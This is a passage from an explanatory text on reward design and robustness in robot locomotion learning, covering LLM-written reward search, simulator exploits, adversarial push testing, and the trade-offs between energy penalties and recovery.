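After five rounds, the program keeps the reward whose policy had the highest F. The whole search runs five times for each task. Policies trained on the resulting rewards outperformed those trained on the benchmark's expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks.

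The search selects rewards by F, so F is now the proxy that matters. For the humanoid, F is forward speed. If a reward led the humanoid to run faster by exploiting the simulator, the search would favour that reward, even if the language model had not written it to encourage the exploit.

A reward can also win by luck, because each candidate gets only one training run during the search and results vary between runs. If all 80 candidates were equally good and their scores were normally distributed, the winner would still score about 2.4 standard deviations above average. Ma and colleagues therefore train five new policies on the final reward before reporting its score. This corrects for a lucky run but not for a flaw in F, because they also use F to score the new policies.

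Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want. In one experiment, a person replaced the automatic feedback with written comments on how the humanoid ran. The researchers then showed 20 people a video of this runner and one of the runner with the best F. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human comments, although it was slightly slower. The paper doesn't report that the faster runner exploited anything, so the result shows only that the runner with the highest score wasn't the one most people preferred.

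In *DrEureka*, the successor to this system, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain that a policy can often raise its score in simulation by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally. A search for the highest score therefore tends to favour reward functions that lack safety terms such as a torque penalty. To address this, they tell the language model to include terms for safety and smoothness.

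On a physical Unitree Go1, the resulting policies walked 34% faster and travelled 20% farther than policies trained with a human-designed setup. The safety instruction accounts for only part of these gains, because the language model also set how the simulator's physics varied. The search for the reward still selects by F, so it may discard a safety term that lowers F too much.

Khandelwal and Gupta's agent was Claude, Anthropic's AI model, running in a coding program that could edit files and start training runs. A person set the general direction, and the agent adjusted reward weights, borrowed terms from existing code and stopped failed runs. It judged the later experiments mainly by velocity error, so it rejected the run with the reward of 174.1.

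Velocity error is a better guide than total reward, but it is also a proxy. It doesn't include wear, energy use or how the gait looks, so a search that minimizes it may drop terms for these unless they also improve tracking. When the agent halved the weight on the term for a regular gait from 1.0 to 0.5, tracking improved slightly. At 0.25 it got worse again, so in this case the search kept some of the term. Khandelwal and Gupta report no exploit of the velocity error.

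The evidence for the best policy is limited. The paper reports that five runs reproduced its velocity error of 0.263, but the two with full results listed also have the same total reward, 153.4, so the runs may have shared a random seed. In that case, they show that the software is repeatable but give little evidence of how the result varies between seeds. Some of the measurements also come from training logs instead of standard test episodes. A replay without noise, scored on a measure the agent was not trained to improve, such as energy use, would better test whether the robot walks well.

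## How reward design affects robustness

Reward hacking and fragility are different problems, but they are easy to confuse because both can produce a robot that does well in training and fails in the laboratory. Some hacked policies are hard to disturb, and a policy that did exactly what its designer wanted in training can fall at the first unfamiliar push.

### When an exploit is fragile

An exploit is fragile if it depends on a condition that holds only in a narrow range, such as one exact friction or motors that respond instantly. In an invented example, an ordinary gait earns 0.8 per step on any floor, while an exploit earns 1 when the friction coefficient is between 0.75 and 0.85 but only 0.1 otherwise. If the simulator always sets friction to 0.8, the exploit earns more. If friction is drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1.25 for each episode, the exploit works in 13% of episodes and averages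 0.22 per step, so the ordinary gait earns more. A policy that can sense friction could still use the exploit on the floors where it works, but it would average only 0.03 more per step than the ordinary gait.

When the simulator no longer let robots slide along walls, Kadian and colleagues' navigation policies that had trained with sliding lost more of their SPL (success weighted by path length) than those that had trained without it. Only the extra loss suggests that the policies depended on the exploit, since sliding helps any policy that brushes a wall. The simulated Ant's jittering gait failed completely on the physical robot.

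*LoComposition* measured how far a simulated exploit can depart from what a real robot can do. It trained a simulated Unitree Go2 quadruped with a tracking reward, an energy penalty, a height map of the ground, and limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities. Without the limits, the policy learned to exploit inaccuracies in the simulator. For the worst combination of joint and limit, it exceeded the limit in 53% of time steps, compared with 0.5% for the full method, averaged over twelve training seeds. The researchers considered the policy unfit for the real robot, so they did not measure how it would have failed there.

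Other exploits work even when the simulated physics is accurate. A robot that stands still to avoid effort penalties earns the same reward on ice as on carpet. Bora's humanoid with the twisted waist fell less often than the corrected one, although the two may have been walking on different terrain. A hacked policy is therefore fragile only if its exploit depends on something that changes outside training.

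### A sound reward and a fragile gait

*LoComposition* tested two of its policies on a real robot, and the one that had done best in simulation was less reliable. That policy was trained with the limits but without the energy penalty. In simulation, it followed commands more accurately and reached harder terrain than any other version, so by the standard of its task it had not hacked its reward.

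| | Without energy penalty | With energy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain level reached in simulation | 3.72 | 3.11 |
| Speed error in simulation | 0.17 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| Speed error with a 20 ms delay | 0.47 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Real robot: ramp up, 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real robot: 10 and 20 cm platforms, ramp down | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Without the energy penalty, the robot bounded and spent 22 to 26% of the time with no foot on the ground, while with the penalty it trotted and always kept at least one foot down. A robot in the air can't push against anything to correct an error, so it depends more on landing at the right moment. The simulated delay changed only the timing and widened the gap between the two policies, which supports this explanation. On the harder course, a difference as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

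In this experiment, a reward term not intended to improve robustness made the robot more robust. Training with random motor delays might also have helped the bounding policy.

### Same reward, different pushes

*Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha et al., 2024) tested controllers for Digit, a humanoid robot, with pulls of known strength. A weight hung from a rope attached to the robot at a height of 122 cm, and a microcontroller released the rope after a set time. The forces ranged from 79 to 214 newtons, up to about half the robot's weight, and lasted 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. Each combination of force, duration and direction got up to five trials with the robot standing, and a fall ended the trials for that combination.

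One reward for a two-legged robot was meant to leave the policy as free as possible. When it had only terms for following the commanded velocity and orientation, the robot hopped on both feet. Adding a term that equals 1 if only one foot was on the ground at some point in the last 0.2 seconds produced walking. When the command is to stand, this term equals 1 whatever the feet do. A reward for keeping both feet down would have penalized the step a robot needs to take when someone pushes it.

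A second policy, trained for comparison, had a clock-based reward, which specifies when each foot should be on the ground. In standing mode, this reward also favours slow foot movement, which discourages recovery steps. The first policy, which had a less restrictive reward, withstood forward and backward pulls better, as its designers had expected. It failed under some sideways pulls for unexplained reasons, and sometimes survived a strong pull but not a weaker one. Chance may account for some of these reversals, because a policy that falls in 20% of trials still has a 33% chance of surviving five trials in a row.

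Van Marum and colleagues then kept the reward and changed the pushes in training. The original pushes had forces of 200 to 800 newtons but lasted only 0.02 seconds. A push's impulse, its force multiplied by its duration, determines how much it changes the robot's speed. The original pushes had impulses of 4 to 16 newton-seconds, while those in the laboratory ranged from 16 to 107, so almost every test was harder than anything the robot had trained on.

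The new training pushes ranged from 20 to 200 newtons and lasted 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, for impulses of up to 100 newton-seconds. The resulting policy survived every test, including an extra 0.5-second pull of 258 newtons in each direction. Early informal tests had suggested that more varied pushes would not help.

This is good evidence that the original reward was compatible with a robust policy. It doesn't show that the reward is irrelevant, because the researchers never retrained the clock-based policy with the longer pushes. They also lengthened the time between new commands, which could have contributed. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45% per pull, although a policy that weak would be unlikely to pass the whole series.

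### The arm that never moved in training

In one case, the reward could not have caused the failure. Bora's policy controlled the legs and waist of a simulated humanoid, while separate motors held the ten arm and neck joints. In an early version, those ten joints stayed fixed throughout training. When one arm was later held out sideways, the robot's tilt grew from 0.24 to 0.97 in two seconds (14° to 56° if the figures are in radians), and it fell. The raised arm put a constant sideways load on the hip joint that already carries the most load in walking.

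If a robot's arms hang still in every training episode, changing the reward can't ensure that its policy will cope with a raised arm. In those episodes, a policy that can cope with a raised arm behaves the same as one that can't, so any reward formula gives both the same return.

Bora fixed this by moving the arms during training, through resting poses, random poses and short sequences at varying speeds. The policy also received the positions and velocities of the arm joints as input, but not the commands that moved them, so a given movement gives the policy the same input whether it comes from a script or a remote operator. A later training stage with faster arm sequences reduced peak tilt during the fastest sequence from 0.34 to 0.21 and drift from 0.37 to 0.14 metres. Like Bora's other results, these come from one training seed in simulation.

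### Gait terms on stairs

Reward terms that prescribe a gait can help on flat ground but hurt on stairs. In *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning* (2024), Li, Wu and colleagues compared three rewards on a physical Unitree Go1, which is 30 cm tall. The basic reward had tracking terms and the usual penalties. The second added hand-written terms for foot timing, foot placement and swing height. The third instead added a style reward learned from recorded motion, as in adversarial motion priors, but the recording came from a policy they had first trained on flat ground.

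| Step height | Basic reward | With hand-written gait terms | With learned style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| 15 cm | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 cm | 40% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are consistent with five trials per cell, so any single percentage is weak evidence, but the ranking is the same at every height. A reward term that sets a fixed swing height for the foot penalizes the higher swing that stairs require. The learned style reward compares the whole movement with the recording, which leaves more room to adapt. In simulation, weighting the style reward too heavily also slowed learning on rough ground.

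*LoComposition* found the same problem with gait rules imposed as soft limits. Rules for air time and the number of feet on the ground lowered the terrain level from 3.72 to 3.33 without the energy penalty, and from 3.11 to 2.65 with it. The paper used twelve seeds per version, so this result is much less likely to be due to chance variation in training.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors*, compared combinations of task rewards, penalties and a style reward on a simulated six-legged robot with 18 joints. The task rewards covered speed and turning, and the penalties covered torque, jerky actions and collisions, among other things. The style reward, based on 8.6 seconds of computed motion on flat ground, encouraged a tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing.

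The robot jittered, followed speed commands poorly and progressed more slowly to difficult terrain, especially stairs, when trained with task rewards and penalties but no style reward. It learned fastest at first with task and style rewards but no penalties, but eventually reached harder terrain with all three. The penalties therefore slowed early learning slightly but did not limit the terrain the robot could eventually cross.

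That comparison measured tracking and terrain, but Liu and colleagues separately tested resistance to pushes by suddenly changing the robot's sideways speed under several controllers. Their own controller withstood changes of up to 0.80 m/s, a learned controller without motion data withstood 0.74 m/s, and a basic one withstood 0.20 m/s. The last two differed mainly in that the better one had learned from a teacher policy with extra information about the robot and the ground. Most of the improvement over the basic controller was therefore possible without a style reward.

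### Training an adversary to topple the robot

Testing a robot with random pushes may miss the few sequences that make it fall. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a second network, the adversary, to find them. The adversary observes the robot's state and chooses a disturbance at every time step. It learns with PPO while the walking policy stays fixed.

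They attacked two policies for the quadruped ANYmal. One was a simple policy that walks without seeing the ground. The other was a much more robust one that had run in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition that its team won. Against the second policy, the adversary could use three kinds of disturbance:

- speed commands of up to 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, and turning commands of up to 0.5 radians per second
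- errors of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its own orientation
- forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet

Each disturbance could change by at most 10% of its maximum per step, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to reach full strength. Without further restrictions, the adversary tended to jump between extremes. A penalty on large network weights made the adversary's output smoother and closer to the errors of real sensors.

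#### Why negating the robot's reward failed

A natural choice is to give the adversary the negative of the robot's reward. When Shi and colleagues tested this, the adversary made the robot follow commands poorly and use large torques, but didn't make it fall.

A fall ends the episode, so all later rewards are 0. If the adversary can make the robot walk so badly that its penalties exceed its tracking reward, the robot's reward per step is negative and the adversary's is positive. If the robot receives −0.2 per step and γ = 0.99, an adversary that keeps it stumbling forever has a return of 20, and toppling it would cut off that reward. If the robot still received 0.3 per step while stumbling, the adversary would have a return of −30 and would do better to topple it at once.

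The negated reward was a proxy for making the robot fall, and by the usual definition the adversary hacked it. Shi and colleagues replaced it with a reward that includes −1 for every step on which the robot hasn't failed. This term alone gives the adversary a return of −100 if the robot never falls and about −39 if it falls after one second. They added smaller terms for tilting the robot, shaking its body and pushing its joints past their torque limits, so the adversary could learn from attacks that almost worked.

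| Adversary's reward | Training rounds to converge | Robot falls |
|---|---|---|
| Full new reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the robot's reward | 320 | No |
| New reward without the −1 per step | 280 | No |
| New reward without tilt and shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| New reward without the torque term | 720 | Yes |

The reward in the third row probably failed for the same reason as the one in the second: an adversary rewarded for shaking the robot can earn more by keeping it upright and shaking it for longer. The last two rows show that the extra terms made learning faster but weren't needed for success.

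#### What the attacks found

Shi and colleagues tested the simple policy against a learned adversary and four standard push tests, all with the same maximum force of 100 newtons on each axis. The adversary caused a fall every time, while the standard tests caused none in 1,000 trials.

The competition policy kept the robot upright under each kind of disturbance alone, but the robot fell under any combination of two. On flat ground, false commands combined with orientation errors of up to 3° made the physical robot fall. With errors of up to 2°, it stayed upright both in simulation and in reality. Errors of almost 3° are realistic, because the real orientation estimate was sometimes off by that much when the robot walked indoors. But an adversary picks the worst sequence of errors, and the experiment did not measure how often such a sequence would occur by chance.

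People found these weaknesses much harder to exploit than an adversary did. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simple policy in simulation, using joysticks. Three succeeded, and the robot survived for an average of 4 to 11.5 seconds against them. An adversary limited to five changes per second and given no joint measurements toppled it in 1.4 seconds. A designer who pushes a robot around by hand for a few minutes could easily mistakenly conclude that it is robust.

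The adversary also toppled a robot whose controller plans movements with a model of the robot instead of a trained policy, so this vulnerability isn't specific to reinforcement learning. *Keep on Going* (2025) extends the approach to humanoids. Its adversary has a limited number of attack steps and learns to use them when the robot is most vulnerable.

#### Training against the attacks

Shi and colleagues then continued training the competition policy with its original reward, replacing the random disturbances with learned attacks 5% of the time. New adversaries could no longer topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The average tracking error changed by less than 0.01 m/s on every terrain tested, so the robot followed commands about as accurately as before. Shi and colleagues warn that too many attacks in training can make a policy overcautious.

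### Weighing rewards against randomization

These experiments support a common explanation of robustness, which concerns training conditions and has little to do with reward terms. Ha and colleagues write in their survey that a policy can become robust to many kinds of uncertainty if designers add noise to the robot's parameters and surroundings during training. Van Marum and colleagues used new pushes, Shi and colleagues used attacks, and Bora used moving arms, and all three methods improved a policy by changing what it experienced.

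Randomization protects mainly against the disturbances it includes. Shi and colleagues trained a policy with pushes only from the front and back, up to 45° off the robot's forward axis, and the robot was vulnerable to sideways pushes. Training against one adversary fixed the weakness on one side, but it took a second adversary to find and fix the weakness on the other. Random pushes in every direction don't guarantee safety either. A policy trained with random forces of up to 100 newtons still failed under learned attacks within the same range, although it withstood stronger attacks than a policy trained without random forces.

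The best recent test of the reward's contribution is by Yan, Egle and colleagues (2026), in *AnSER*, who trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid to recover its balance with as few steps as possible. Their reward uses the point

ξ = x + v·√(h/g),

where x and v are the position and velocity of the robot's centre of mass, h is its height and g is gravitational acceleration. On flat ground, ξ is roughly where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. For a centre of mass 0.7 metres up, a push that adds 0.5 m/s moves ξ by 13 cm. If ξ stays close enough to its planned position, the robot can recover by shifting its weight on its feet. If not, it has to change its next step.

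The reward subtracts 2 whenever the error in ξ is too large to correct without changing the step. In that case, it also adds as much as 20 if the policy plans a step that would bring ξ back to its target. The baseline policy used the reward from *MuJoCo Playground*, which has terms for air time, foot height and slipping feet. Both policies trained with the same randomized physics. The table shows results from 2,000 simulated pushes of up to 200 newtons, each lasting 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

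| | *MuJoCo Playground* reward | Full new method | New method without the step bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 94.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Time to recover | 0.49 s | 0.34 s | 0.66 s |
| Distance moved while recovering | 10.2 cm | 6.6 cm | 6.0 cm |

The step bonus halved the recovery time but made no difference to whether the robot recovered. The higher success rate must therefore come from something else, which could be the other reward terms or changes outside the reward. For example, the new policy plans its footsteps explicitly and observes the error in its centre of mass. Observing that error is an alternative to Bora's repair, because a raised arm shifts the centre of mass, which the policy can detect even if it can't observe the arm. The two policies may also have trained with different pushes, since the list of shared randomizations doesn't include pushes.

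A reward for recovering balance can encourage the robot to lose it. The step bonus is available only when the robot is off balance, so with a good plan the robot could earn up to 18 more per step than it would in balance. Another term, worth up to 30, rewards keeping ξ near its target. If the distances are in metres, a 5 cm error reduces this term by about 19, slightly more than the most the robot could gain from the bonus. Yan and colleagues report no such exploit, but lowering the weight of this term might create one.

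In these results, the conditions a robot meets in training seem to largely determine which disturbances it can survive, while the reward seems to affect how it recovers and whether its gait leaves room for error. The bounding Go2 shows that the reward can also determine whether a robot falls.

### Efficient motion and readiness

Penalties on effort and jerky movement usually conflict only slightly with recovery. A robot that is about to fall has to move fast, which increases the penalties, but falling loses far more reward. If a recovery step adds a penalty of 0.1 for ten time steps, the total penalty is 1. With a reward of 1 per time step and γ = 0.99, falling loses a future return of about 100.

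The larger conflict is over what the robot does between disturbances. A wide stance or tensed legs can help it survive a push, but they use energy at every step. If a push arrives with probability p per step, readiness lowers the chance of falling by d, and a fall loses a return of V, then readiness is worthwhile as long as its cost per step is below

p·d·V.

If a robot is pushed once every two seconds and the simulator runs at fifty steps a second, the chance of a push at each step, p, is 0.01. If staying ready for pushes prevents one fall in every twenty pushes, and the reward lost in a fall, V, is 100, then readiness is worth up to 0.05 per step. If training includes no pushes, readiness is worth nothing, and even a tiny energy penalty will remove it. Reward weights and training pushes therefore have to be tuned together. A penalty that was harmless with frequent pushes can produce a fragile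 gait without them.

Some hardware results fit this account. When van Marum and colleagues commanded the Digit robot to walk at 1 m/s, their learned policies used at least 33 joules per metre more than the manufacturer's controller and made the robot stomp audibly. The researchers suggest that the policies kept the robot constantly braced for a push, but they didn't test this. A hardware failure also prevented them from measuring the energy use of the policy trained with longer pushes.

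An energy penalty that is too large can make a robot unable to hold itself up. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), an energy weight of 0.5 left a physical AlienGo quadruped crouching, with too little torque to support its body. The same kind of reward had worked on the smaller Go1 with weights of up to 1.0. *PROMO* (2026) trains a single quadruped policy whose priorities an operator can change while it runs. On hardware, favouring efficiency cut energy use by 11 to 30% compared with a balanced setting, but the robot also lifted its feet less, which would make it more likely to trip. The paper did not measure the forces in its push tests, so it can't show how much this reduces robustness.

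Efficiency and recovery can improve together. Yan and colleagues' G1 policy recovered faster than the baseline and used less than a third of the energy per metre, because it didn't constantly take rapid steps to keep its balance. The energy-saving trot in *LoComposition* also did better on the real robot than the bounding gait.

Perception can reduce the conflict between energy efficiency and robustness on rough ground. With its height map, the efficient Go2 policy lifted its feet by 2.3 cm on flat ground and 5.7 cm on uneven ground, so it spent the extra energy only where it was useful. Without the map, the same reward trained the robot to hold one leg far out in front to feel for obstacles, and the terrain level fell from 3.1 to 1.4. But a height map can't show a push coming, so a robot that has to withstand pushes must spend energy staying ready for them all the time.
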